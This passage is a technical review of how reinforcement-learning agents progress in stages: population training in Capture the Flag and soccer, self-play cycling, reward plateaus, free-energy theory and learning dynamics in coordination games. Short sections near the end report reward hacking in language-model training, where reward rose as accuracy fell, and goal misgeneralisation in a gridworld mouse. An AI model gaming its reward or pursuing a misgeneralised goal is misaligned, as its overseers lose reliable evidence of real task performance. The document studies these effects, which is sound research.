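*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained on a team game in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A team scores by taking the opponents' flag to its own base while its own flag is safe there. Players can tag opponents, and a tagged player is sent back to their own base. The agents' only inputs are the pixels on the screen and the points they receive.

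Instead of using self-play, Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together in a method called *population-based training*. The agents play with and against one another, and from time to time a weak agent is replaced by a slightly altered copy of a stronger one. To choose the other players in a match, the program gives each candidate a weight that depends on p, the estimated probability of beating it:

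weight = exp( −(p − ½)² / 2σ² ), with σ = 1/6

An equally strong candidate has a weight of 1, while one the agent would beat 90% of the time has a weight of about 0.06. Most matches are therefore close enough for the result to be informative.

Each agent also has its own internal reward, which assigns a value to each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. These values change when agents are copied, and agents whose values help them win are more likely to pass them on.

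To track behaviour, the researchers divided play into two-second segments and used an algorithm to sort them into 32 groups. They split the 450,000 games of training into three stages. Early on, the agents learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. In the middle stage they very often followed their teammates, but they had mostly stopped doing so by the end. Late in training, they again commonly defended their home base.

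*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) attributes the decline in following teammates to agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. This is plausible, since two agents that stay together can't attack one base and defend the other at the same time, but the frequency of following alone can't confirm it. The agents' Elo rating rose steadily, so the rating alone gave little reason to suspect three stages. It passed that of average human players after about 100,000 games and of strong players after about 180,000.

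### Simulated soccer

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used a similar method to train a population of 32 agents to play two-a-side soccer. Matches lasted up to 45 seconds and ended at the first goal. Agents got rewards for goals. To guide early learning, they also got small *shaping rewards* for moving towards the ball and sending it towards the opponents' goal.

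The agents began with random movement and soon learned to chase the ball. Teammates crowded around it, and the share of time they spent at least five metres apart dropped. Later they ran at the ball less directly and spread out again. The overall rate of passing stayed flat throughout training, but passes of more than ten metres became much more common, eventually as common as interceptions over the same distance.

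Better evidence of cooperation comes from a test in which a player has the ball, two opponents block its way, and a teammate waits on one side. After 5 billion training steps, the agent's team completed 0 passes in 100 episodes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, the same agent's team completed 76 and 56.

The researchers also changed parts of what an agent observed and measured how much its choice of action changed. The ball's position affected that choice early in training. The positions of other players began to matter more after about 5 billion steps, when the agents were spreading out, and a teammate's position had more effect than either opponent's. This suggests that the agents had begun to take one another into account, and that the wider spacing was not just a side effect of chasing the ball less.

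### Separating competition from the training method

Hide-and-seek provides the clearest evidence that competition can drive a long sequence of stages, because the reward stayed the same throughout and there was neither a population of agents nor an evolving internal reward. One could test a particular link in the sequence by freezing the seekers before they learn to use ramps and continuing to train the hiders. If the hiders still learned to lock the ramps away, the seekers' use of ramps would not be the cause.

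In Capture the Flag, the agents' internal rewards changed along with their opponents. Agents initially valued picking up the opponents' flag highly. Later this value fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Agents resumed defending their home base as that penalty grew, so they may have been responding to better opponents, the new rewards, or both. Even if the new rewards were the cause, competition had an indirect influence, because those rewards spread by helping agents win.

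The same problem arises in soccer, where the agents chased the ball while they were directly rewarded for it, and chased it less as that reward lost relative importance. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank towards zero early in training and grew again near the end. In both games, agents came to value defence late, possibly because preventing goals matters little until the opponents can score.

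Jaderberg and colleagues trained weaker versions of their agent, which give some idea of what each component adds. They tested several versions on a task called fetch, in which two teammates collect flags without opponents.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with the game's standard points as reward | 9 |
| Population, same rewards | 14 |
| Population with evolving internal rewards | 23 |
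| As above, with a network that works on two timescales | 37 |

Population training also adjusted settings such as the learning rate, so the gain from 9 to 14 flags isn't due only to more varied partners and opponents. Agents that trained on fetch itself collected 44 flags, so competition is not necessary for this kind of teamwork. The table compares only the finished agents, so it doesn't show which part of the training produced the three stages.

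In the full game, self-play agents that were rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. They got one reward after 4,500 steps, whereas hide-and-seek gives a reward at every step after the preparation phase. This may explain why the hiders and seekers learned without extra rewards.

### When rivals go round in circles

A new strategy can beat the last one without being better overall. For example, if an agent starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors and always trains against its latest version, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it every time, but the agent only cycles through the same three strategies. The matching-pennies learners of Rudd-Jones and colleagues cycled similarly.

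*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this as a weakness of plain self-play, in which agents may forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves. One remedy, *fictitious self-play*, trains the agent against an equal mixture of all its past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to an even mix of rock and paper is paper, not scissors. Later versions still change their choice, but less and less often, and the pool approaches the equilibrium of one third each.

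Many past opponents are too weak to teach the agent much. *Prioritised* fictitious self-play therefore picks opponent B from the pool with probability

f(P(A beats B)) / Σ f(P(A beats C))

where A is the learning agent and the sum runs over every candidate C. With f(p) = 1 − p, for example, three opponents that A beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time would be chosen in about 7%, 33% and 60% of matches.

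More complicated games can have the same circular structure. When Liu and colleagues compared ten soccer teams from different training schemes, they found three that beat one another in a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B did so in 71.1% against C, and C in 65.3% against A. Elo ratings placed B first and wrongly predicted that it would beat A. These teams trained separately, so the result shows that such cycles are possible in soccer, but not that a single training run goes through them.

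Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, measured such rings directly, although they used evolution instead of reinforcement learning. A language model repeatedly rewrote small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer's memory, and each round produced a new champion. When each champion had to face as many as ten predecessors instead of only the latest one, the number of three-way rings fell by 77%. Champions that had faced only the latest predecessor formed more rings, but they still got better, on average, at beating programs written by people.

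Training against old versions also has a drawback. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training methods in a card game. With PPO and limited training, agents trained against their current selves won 43.5% of games against a scripted opponent called Smart, while those trained against earlier checkpoints won 40.6%. The study suggests that varied opponents weaken the learning signal in short runs but might make agents more robust in longer ones.

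To distinguish cycling from progress, researchers can save checkpoints and play each one against all the others. Later versions should beat all the earlier ones if skills accumulate, and lose to some of them if the agents are cycling. Agents can also lose skills even as their strategies become more elaborate, as Baker and colleagues found when they tested hide-and-seek agents from each stage on other tasks. Agents from the last stage were 20% better than those from the first at finding a box, locking it and returning to their starting point. But agents from the running-and-chasing stage were extremely good at keeping track of boxes that had moved out of sight, and later agents lost that ability.

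### Language models that play themselves

More recently, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models, training them on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One model played both sides. Its win rate against a version of itself from 16 training steps earlier was 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. The win rate stayed flat even though the models improved substantially. In one model, the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

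When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning gains were smaller and levelled off. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit that opponent.

They describe habits of reasoning that became more common during training, such as calculating expected values, but no sequence of strategies and counter-strategies like that in hide-and-seek. Their method keeps a separate running average of the reward for each side of each game and judges every result against the relevant average. The most abrupt change they report is a failure in training without these averages. Unstable updates, rather than an opponent's new strategy, caused the models to stop writing out their reasoning. Its length fell from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and the reasoning score dropped from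 44% to 40%.

In another form of self-play, one copy of a model, the Proposer, writes problems for another, the Solver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes systems that do this without human-written tasks, such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, and identifies stability as the main difficulty. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies stability in a setup where the Solver predicts the output of short computer programs. When the researchers removed the filter that decides which problems enter the training data, training collapsed irreversibly, whatever the reward. The same happened in a small artificial language, where the model had no prior knowledge of the syntax and every answer was a single integer.

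The collapse was faster when the Proposer had access to the correct answers but the Solver's reward did not depend on them. In hide-and-seek, the simulation always determines whether a seeker can see a hider, a safeguard that this setup lacks. The Proposer can change the problems, so a rising reward may mean only that the two copies have drifted towards tasks that are easy to score on.

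## Why a single learner improves in steps

The seekers in hide-and-seek took 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps. The hiders were probably only part of the reason, because the skill is hard to discover by chance against any opponent. Agents that train alone on tasks that never change also plateau for long periods and then improve quickly.

### Success that feeds itself

The simplest explanation is that an agent learns only from what it does. If it rarely performs an action, it rarely gets the reward for it, and its policy hardly changes. Once the action succeeds more often, the agent gets more reward from it and chooses it more often still.

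Suppose an agent has two actions, one paying 1 and the other 0, and picks the paying one with probability J. A policy-gradient learner can store its preference between them as a single number. J depends on this number through an S-shaped curve with slope J(1 − J). The average update to the preference is also J(1 − J), because the agent follows the slope of its own expected return. Multiplying the two gives the speed at which the success rate changes:

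dJ/dt = J²(1 − J)²

In supervised learning, a teacher shows the right action even when the learner would not have chosen it. The learning speed is then J(1 − J)², which is 1/J times the speed of reinforcement learning. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) attribute the plateaus of reinforcement learning to the extra factor of J in its speed. The table shows how long each kind of learner takes, in arbitrary units.

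| Rise in success rate | Learning from own rewards | Learning from a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 2.5 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 13 |

An agent that learns from its own rewards may start with a success rate of 0.1%. Getting to 10% then takes 97% of the time it needs to reach 90%. Its learning curve therefore looks flat and then jumps, even though the same equation describes its learning throughout.

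Reward can also plateau at an intermediate level when an agent finds a good action before the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts by choosing them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, for an average reward of 0.149. The preference for each action changes at a rate equal to its probability times its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. This rate is 0.01 × 0.851, or about 0.009, for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751, or about 0.038, for the second-best. The policy therefore shifts toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. If the first two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy comes close to the optimum within 100 updates.

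Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why the policy stays with the second-best action for so long. Suppose the agent takes that action 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. The worst action pulls the average reward down to 0.893, so the second-best action, at 0.9, is still above average. Because the agent takes the second-best action so often, its preference for that action grows more than six times as fast as its preference for the best one. The best action can catch up only once the agent has almost stopped taking the worst one.

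Mei and Osband tried to remove this trap by giving less weight to updates from rare actions that do worse than average. The policy then escaped much faster from the same unfavourable start, which is good evidence that they identified the cause. The ordinary method provably reaches the best action in the end, so its plateau is temporary, but it can last exponentially long.

Plateaus are longer in tasks that need several good choices in a row. In an experiment in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), an agent made four choices in a row, with four actions available each time. At the start, it picked each wrong action 31% of the time and the best one 7% of the time, so it picked the best action all four times in only about one in 42,000 attempts. It quickly got within about 0.1 of the best possible return, then stayed there for about 7 million iterations. The starting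 policy was deliberately bad, so this is an extreme case.

### Skills that compete

Schaul and colleagues add another cause, which applies when one network has to learn several skills. In their smallest example, an agent faces one of two situations, each with its own right action. The network has some parameters for each situation and one that both share, a general leaning towards one of the actions. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates in the two situations, then

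dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

and the same holds for J₂ with the labels swapped. The first term is the self-feeding growth described above, doubled because two parameters now contribute to it. The second is interference: pushing the shared leaning towards one action pushes it away from the other.

For example, with success rates of 10% and 30%, the stronger skill improves at a rate of 0.069 while the weaker one declines at 0.003. Interference fades as the stronger skill nears 100%, because there is little left to learn about it. The weaker skill can recover only then, and by that time it may be so rare that it generates hardly any reward. Total performance plateaus near the halfway mark until the weaker skill recovers.

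In a typical run with eight situations, the learner picked up about three skills before the first plateau and then the rest one at a time. Each plateau lasted much longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest this is partly because the skills learned last have been suppressed the longest.

The plateaus occur only when skills interfere with each other and the training data depend on the agent's current policy. The plateaus largely disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each skill its own network or trained the agent on randomly chosen actions. The same two changes can be used to test whether plateaus in a larger task have this cause. Schaul and colleagues suspect that they do in Atari games such as Ms Pac-Man, where eating ghosts and avoiding them may interfere, but they note that many agents learn complex tasks without any visible plateau.

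### Regret against complexity

Elliott and colleagues propose instead that an agent can stay with a poor policy because that policy is simpler, and that it switches to a better but more complex one only after enough data has accumulated.

The theorem is about an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all settings of the network's parameters instead of choosing one. After n trajectories (records of whole episodes), it gives each setting w a weight proportional to its initial weight times exp(−n · Gₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) is the regret of w estimated from those trajectories. The learner mostly behaves like the solution with the most total weight around it. That total is larger when the solution has lower regret and when more nearby settings are almost as good.

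The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures the second factor. Among the parameter settings near a solution, the volume of those with regret within ε of the solution's own shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. If a network has a single parameter w and its regret is w², the settings with regret below 0.0001 are those within 0.01 of the solution, and λ is 1/2. If the regret is w⁴, they are those within 0.1, and λ is 1/4. The theory counts the second solution as simpler because its parameter needs a less precise value.

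After n trajectories, a setting whose regret exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n has lost nearly all its weight. What remains is a region with a volume of about (1/n)^λ, in which each setting has a weight of about e^(−nG). Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the solution's *free energy*, to a good approximation when n is large:

F = nG + λ log n

The solution with the lowest free energy has the most weight. Free energy includes a regret term that grows with n, the amount of data, and a complexity term that grows only with log n. Complexity therefore matters most when there is little data, and with enough data the solution with the lowest regret has the most weight.

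Now compare a simple solution, with regret G₁ and coefficient λ₁, with a better but more complex one, with G₂ and λ₂. They have equal weight at the critical sample size n\*, where

n\*G₁ + λ₁ log n\* = n\*G₂ + λ₂ log n\*

Collecting the regrets on one side and the coefficients on the other, and writing δG for G₁ − G₂ and δλ for λ₂ − λ₁, gives

n\*/log n\* = δλ/δG

Between the first two long stages of the gridworld experiment described below, the estimated complexity rises by about 98. If we assume a regret gap of 0.05, the right-hand side is about 1,955 and n\* is about 19,300 trajectories. Halving the gap to 0.025 slightly more than doubles n\*, to about 41,600.

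The switch is abrupt because a solution's weight depends exponentially on its free energy. In this example, the simple solution has more than 5,000 times the weight of the complex one with 1% fewer trajectories than n\*, and the ratio is roughly reversed with 1% more.

### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott and colleagues used an ordinary policy-gradient learner to test this theory's predictions that regret would fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that λ would rise at each drop. The learner steered the mouse mentioned earlier on an open 11-by-11 grid. Reaching the cheese after T steps gives a reward of γ^(T−1), so shorter paths earn more, and an episode in which the mouse never reaches the cheese earns nothing. The cheese appears in a random cell with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. Because the task has only 14,520 possible states, they could calculate the regret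 exactly.

After a brief period of random movement, a typical run has two long plateaus before it reaches an optimal policy.

| Policy | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| Drifting | moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is |
| Corner | takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way |
| Optimal | takes a shortest path to the cheese |

Some runs also include a version of the corner policy that ignores the cheese. Elliott and colleagues treat a policy as a list of four action probabilities for every state so they can detect these stages automatically with the distance cutoff described earlier.

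They then trained 25 networks from different seeds with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, because most runs with these values showed both transitions. At six checkpoints in each stage, they sampled parameters near the trained network's and measured the average rise in regret. They estimated λ by multiplying this rise by 1,000, a constant set by their sampling method. As predicted, λ rose sharply when the regret fell. Its mean was 28 for the drifting policy, 126 for the corner policy and 329 for the optimal one, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85.

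The last estimate needs some care because it describes a fairly wide neighbourhood of the solution. A λ of 329 means that the regret rose by about 0.33 on average, when the maximum reward for an episode is 1, so the sampled networks were a good deal worse than the trained one.

During the final stage, λ gradually fell again while the policy hardly changed, so a log of behaviour alone would not show the fall. Elliott and colleagues attribute it to the agent representing the same behaviour more simply as training continued.

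### Settings that skip a stage

The sequence of stages depends on the task. If the cheese is always in the corner during training (α = 0), the mouse learns only to go to the corner. If the cheese is always in a random cell (α = 1), the corner has no special value and the intermediate stages never appear. Between these extremes, Elliott and colleagues tried twelve combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 seeds each. Every run with γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7 went straight from the drifting policy to the optimal one, as did some runs with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7.

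The free-energy formula allows a learner to skip the corner policy. With the estimated complexities and the assumed regret gap of 0.05 between the first two policies, the corner policy overtakes the drifting one at about 19,300 trajectories. If the optimal policy's regret is 0.2 lower than the drifting policy's, the optimal policy overtakes the drifting one earlier, at about 14,400 trajectories. In this example, skipping requires a total gap of more than about 0.154. A larger α should make skipping more likely, because the optimal policy gains most when the cheese is often away from the corner.

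The timing of the first transition is harder to reconcile with the theory. Elliott and colleagues found that the number of updates before the mouse switches from drifting to the corner policy is close to

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

with errors of at most about 9%. A lower γ brings the transition forward, as the theory suggests, because indirect routes then cost more. But a higher α delays it. At γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the transition from about 850 updates to about 990. Elliott and colleagues themselves argue that a higher α strengthens the incentive to leave the drifting policy. If it does, and the complexities stay the same, n\* should fall. Perhaps the complexities change with α too, or perhaps something other than this tradeoff sets the timing.

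The absolute numbers don't match either. Each update uses 9,600 episodes, so 19,300 trajectories would amount to about two updates, whereas the observed 990 updates correspond to about 9.5 million episodes. For n\* to be that large, the regret gap would have to be less than 0.0002, which seems far too small given that the corner policy reliably collects cheese that a drifting mouse often misses. The theory can include a constant that rescales the regret and changes n\*, but there is not yet a way to determine its value for an ordinary training run. For now, the formula can help predict the order in which policies should appear, but not when the agent should switch between them.

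### What the experiment leaves open

The theorem applies to an idealised learner, whose weight can move between solutions however far apart they are, whereas gradient training changes one network a little at a time. Exactly how the two are related is still an open problem, so the evidence for a link is empirical, and so far it comes from one network design in one small environment. The proof also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. Deterministic tasks like this one meet that condition if the network can represent an optimal policy, but many tasks with random outcomes don't. At solutions that are only locally optimal, such as an intermediate stage, the theorem needs a further condition that would have to be checked case by case.

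The simpler explanations might also account for the plateaus. The self-feeding problem arises here because a mouse that moves only up and left never reaches cheese below it or to its right, so it gets no reward from which to learn those moves. Interference could contribute too, since one network must handle both levels with the cheese in the corner and levels with it elsewhere, which often call for opposite moves.

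The rise in λ fits the prediction of the complexity explanation, but it doesn't show that complexity caused the delay. A policy that depends on where the cheese is needs more precise parameters than one that ignores it, whatever made it slow to learn. A better test would be to force a small share of random moves during training, correct the updates for them, and leave the reward unchanged. If the plateaus became much shorter, lack of experience was probably the main cause, whereas little change would favour the complexity explanation. Training separate networks on corner levels and other levels would similarly test whether interference causes the plateaus.

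### Stopping before the last stage

Whatever their cause, plateaus can mislead anyone deciding when to end a run. In the example that Elliott and colleagues plot, the mouse still follows the corner policy after 2,000 updates. An engineer who stops training once the return has been flat for several hundred updates could easily end up with that policy. The agent would look competent because it reaches the cheese whenever the cheese is in the corner or on the way there. With the cheese anywhere else, it would walk to the corner and stay there.

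This is a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal in much of its training. The early policy is competent at pursuing that other goal, and more training replaces the policy rather than refining it.

In the theory, a simple policy can beat a better one whenever

δλ > (n/log n) · δG

With a complexity difference of 98 and 10,000 trajectories, the simple policy is favoured as long as its regret exceeds the more complex policy's by less than 0.09. With a million trajectories, that margin shrinks to about 0.001. More data helps, but a policy with an almost perfect return can still have the wrong goal if the situations that would expose it are rare in training. When α is 0, such situations never occur, and the corner policy is optimal in training. The obvious precaution is to test the agent on levels with the cheese in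 unusual places, regardless of its training return.

Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Such a model might learn to favour longer answers because length is simpler to judge than quality. They offer no experiments on this.

### Sudden gains in language models

Reinforcement learning also trains language models to solve maths and coding problems. Typically, a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the update for that problem is zero, as Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *POPE*. This is common. When they gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts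 at each problem in a standard maths set, it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest report of a plateau followed by a jump. The researchers invented a programming language for a puzzle about sorting robots by their coloured tape, so no model could have seen solutions to it. The model they started with failed every problem in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help. Rewarding the share of test cases passed helped for about 100 steps, but then progress stalled with almost no complete solutions. When they trained with this partial reward first and then switched to pass-or-fail, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were fully correct for about 450 steps, and then the share rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

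This result fits well with the idea that each success makes further successes more likely. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a success occurs only about once every 13 steps. The warm-up mattered because it made success possible. Storing and reusing successful attempts also made the jump happen earlier, as expected if a shortage of successes was limiting learning, although the model then took longer to converge. In a harder family of puzzles, the model produced no complete solutions even with the warm-up, so a long plateau does not guarantee a later jump.

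The mixture of training problems affects how long a plateau lasts. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks that need L correct steps in a row. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the model solves 11% of 10-step problems, 1% of 20-step problems and almost no 40-step ones. If practice on the 10-step problems raises the rate to 90% per step, the model solves 12% of the 20-step problems, enough to start learning from them directly. They prove that small increases in problem length lead to steady progress, while large ones lead to long plateaus and sudden jumps. They saw the same contrast when training language models to multiply numbers. The models improved steadily when the digit lengths were closely spaced, but when the lengths were widely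 spaced, accuracy on the longer multiplications stayed near zero for long periods, and for some it never rose.

Easier problems don't always help, though. Qu and colleagues trained a model on two problems, one easy and one hard. When trained on the hard problem alone, the model usually got no reward until one lucky success, after which it learned quickly. When they added an unrelated easy problem, the model mastered the easy one but stalled on the hard one. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but the model still took many more steps than with the hard problem alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the interference that Schaul and colleagues described. Their result is compatible with the theorem of Huang and colleagues, which requires a gradual progression of related problems. But it suggests that gaps in difficulty aren't the only obstacle, since an easy problem can also hold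 back learning on a hard one.

More randomness didn't help much either. When Qu and colleagues rewarded the model for varying its choice of words, its output became increasingly random and it solved hardly any additional hard problems. Showing the model the first part of a human solution worked better, because some attempts then succeeded and it could learn from them. It later solved more of the problems without the hint. Learning is therefore limited by a lack of successful attempts rather than a lack of variety.

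### Jumps in entropy and rewards that mislead

Other changes leave accuracy unchanged. A language model's *entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy, sometimes very quickly. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recalls a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. A model with very low entropy keeps producing similar answers, so it has few differences in reward to learn from.

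Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, raised the entropy again by adding a stage between two rounds of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model learned to imitate a slightly more random version of itself, without any reward. Entropy rose slowly, then jumped after about nine steps. Accuracy on a set of maths problems and a set of graduate-level science questions stayed within its normal variation, but after the jump the model's sampled answers first departed from its most likely answer sooner, after about 50 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than about 57.

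Yang and colleagues suggest that some unlikely continuations became just probable enough to appear in the model's own samples, and that each one led into unfamiliar text, where the next choice was also less certain. As with the reward plateaus, the process reinforces itself because the model trains on what it generates, but here it increases variety rather than success. The tradeoff between regret and complexity does little to explain the jump, because performance did not change. The jump also occurred in the imitation stage, so it is not evidence that reinforcement learning itself produces such jumps.

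The reward can also rise while the model gets worse. In *reward hacking*, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Verma describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Both main explanations could apply here, since a shortcut that the model discovers by chance is reinforced like any other success, and a shortcut is often simpler to represent than a real solution.

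One run can't distinguish between these explanations, and a long climb alone doesn't show a sudden transition. To find out whether the hacking began abruptly, a researcher could save the model's outputs throughout training and count how many use the shortcut. If chance discovery is the main cause, the count should stay near zero for a while and then rise quickly, at different times in runs with different random seeds. Reusing a few early examples of the shortcut should make the rise come earlier, as reusing successful attempts did for Sun and colleagues.

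## How learning agents change one another's course

Sparse rewards and interference can delay a single agent's learning even though its task stays the same. When several agents learn together, each one also changes which actions bring the others reward. To follow both effects at once, researchers treat the group as a *dynamical system*, which consists of numbers that describe every agent's current policy and a rule for how those numbers change. For small games, the rule is simple enough to show how gradually changing one setting can make behaviour change abruptly.

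### The equation for Boltzmann Q-learning

In Boltzmann Q-learning, an agent picks each action with a probability that depends on its value estimates. If Qᵢ is the estimate for action i, its probability is

xᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(Qₖ/T)

The *temperature* T controls exploration. When T is near zero, the agent almost always takes its top-rated action, and when T is very high, it picks at random. After each play, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received.

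Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, average this process over many small updates in a game that has no states. An estimate then changes at the rate α(rᵢ − Qᵢ), where rᵢ is the average reward for action i given what the other agents currently do. Substituting this into the formula for xᵢ gives the standard equation:

(dxᵢ/dt) / xᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) − T · (ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ)

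Here r̄ is the agent's current average reward, and one unit of time corresponds to T/α updates. The payoff term, rᵢ − r̄, makes better-than-average actions more common. The exploration term pulls the policy towards uniform play. Each agent has its own copy of the equation, and the copies are coupled because rᵢ depends on the other agents' policies. Strictly, the equation describes a modified algorithm that updates rare actions as fast as common ones, a change that affects learning time most.

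### Two agents that gain by matching

Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between A and B, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Let m be one agent's probability of choosing A minus its probability of choosing B. The other agent then earns (1 + m)/2 on average by choosing A and (1 − m)/2 by choosing B, a difference of m in favour of A.

If both agents choose A 80% of the time, the payoff term for A is 0.12 and the exploration term is 0.277 × T. At T = 0.4 the payoff term is slightly larger, so A becomes more common. At T = 0.6 the exploration term is larger, so the agents drift back towards random play.

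A *fixed point* is a set of policies at which all change stops. For two agents with the same lean, the two terms cancel when

m = tanh(m/2T)

Random play, m = 0, always solves the equation. The right-hand side is a tanh function, an S-shaped curve through zero. Its slope starts at 1/(2T) and falls as m grows, so the curve meets the straight line on the left-hand side again only if 1/(2T) exceeds 1, which requires T < 1/2.

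| Temperature | Lean | Chance of choosing the shared action | Rounds that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.49 | 0.24 | 62% | 53% |
| 0.45 | 0.53 | 76% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 86% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |

Below T = 1/2, random play is still a fixed point but is unstable, because a small shared lean grows at the rate 1/2 − T. Two stable fixed points also appear, one for each convention. Such a change in the number or stability of fixed points as a setting varies is called a *bifurcation*. The *basin of attraction* of a fixed point is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. In this game, the agents end up with A if the sum of their leans is positive and with B if it is negative.

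### How slow annealing imitates a stage

Researchers often lower exploration gradually during training, which they call annealing. Suppose T falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 10,000 episodes, and the agents always stay at the nearest stable fixed point as it moves. They match in 50% of rounds until episode 5,000. The match rate then climbs to 91% by episode 7,000 and 99% by episode 8,000, and hardly changes afterwards. It would therefore have two long stages with a transition between them, although the temperature fell at a constant rate.

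Real agents lag behind the values in the table near the threshold, because a small lean grows very slowly there. Suppose each episode advances the equation by one unit of time, and the agents have a shared lean of 0.001 when T crosses 1/2. They need about 300 more episodes to reach a lean of 0.1. By then the temperature would support a lean of about 0.41, and the agents pass 0.4 within the next hundred episodes. The delay makes the transition later and sharper than in the table.

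The change would appear even later in the reward. The share of matching rounds is (1 + m²)/2, where m is the lean, so a lean of 0.1 raises it only from 50% to 50.5%. Averaging the lean over seeds would also hide the new behaviour, because each run adopts a convention at random and the mean stays near zero even when every run has a strong convention.

The agents' behaviour does change in this example, but the schedule for T determines when. Holding T at 0.4 from the beginning would produce the same convention much sooner.

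### Unequal payoffs, jumps and hysteresis

If matching on A gives a reward of 1.5 while matching on B still gives 1, A is the better choice against a random partner. The agents therefore favour A even at high temperatures. As the temperature T falls from 1 to 0.5, their probability of choosing A rises smoothly from about 65% to 94%.

Heating has a different effect if the agents start with the poorer convention, B. At low temperatures both conventions are stable, so agents that have settled on B stay there. As the temperature T rises, they choose B less often, down to about 82% of the time at T ≈ 0.36. At that temperature the stable fixed point for B merges with an unstable one and both disappear in a *saddle-node bifurcation*. The agents then switch to choosing A about 98% of the time, and their average reward rises from about 0.73 to 1.45. They do not return to B when the temperature is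 lowered again.

At T = 0.2, the agents' behaviour depends on earlier temperatures, an effect called *hysteresis*. In this game, a schedule that only lowers exploration from a high starting value would not cause a jump, but one that raises it again partway through training could.

The jump can also make things worse. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse the same equation with *catastrophe theory*, a branch of mathematics that studies how gradual changes can have sudden effects. In one of their examples, a Stag Hunt, two agents get 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than 60% of the time.

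Leonardos and Piliouras started a pair of agents near mutual stag hunting, raised exploration and then lowered it back to zero. The agents switched to hare and stayed there, ending with half the reward of mutual stag hunting. If both agents have the same temperature, the equation is the mirror image of the one for the two conventions above, and stag hunting disappears at the same temperature, about 0.36. It disappears first, despite its higher reward, because it is the worse choice against a random partner.

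Whether such changes raise or lower reward depends on the game. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that exploration can multiply or divide every agent's eventual reward by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game, even when only one agent explores. They also study a coordination game in which each agent prefers a different convention. When one agent's exploration schedule was held fixed, the convention the pair ended up with depended on the other agent's schedule.

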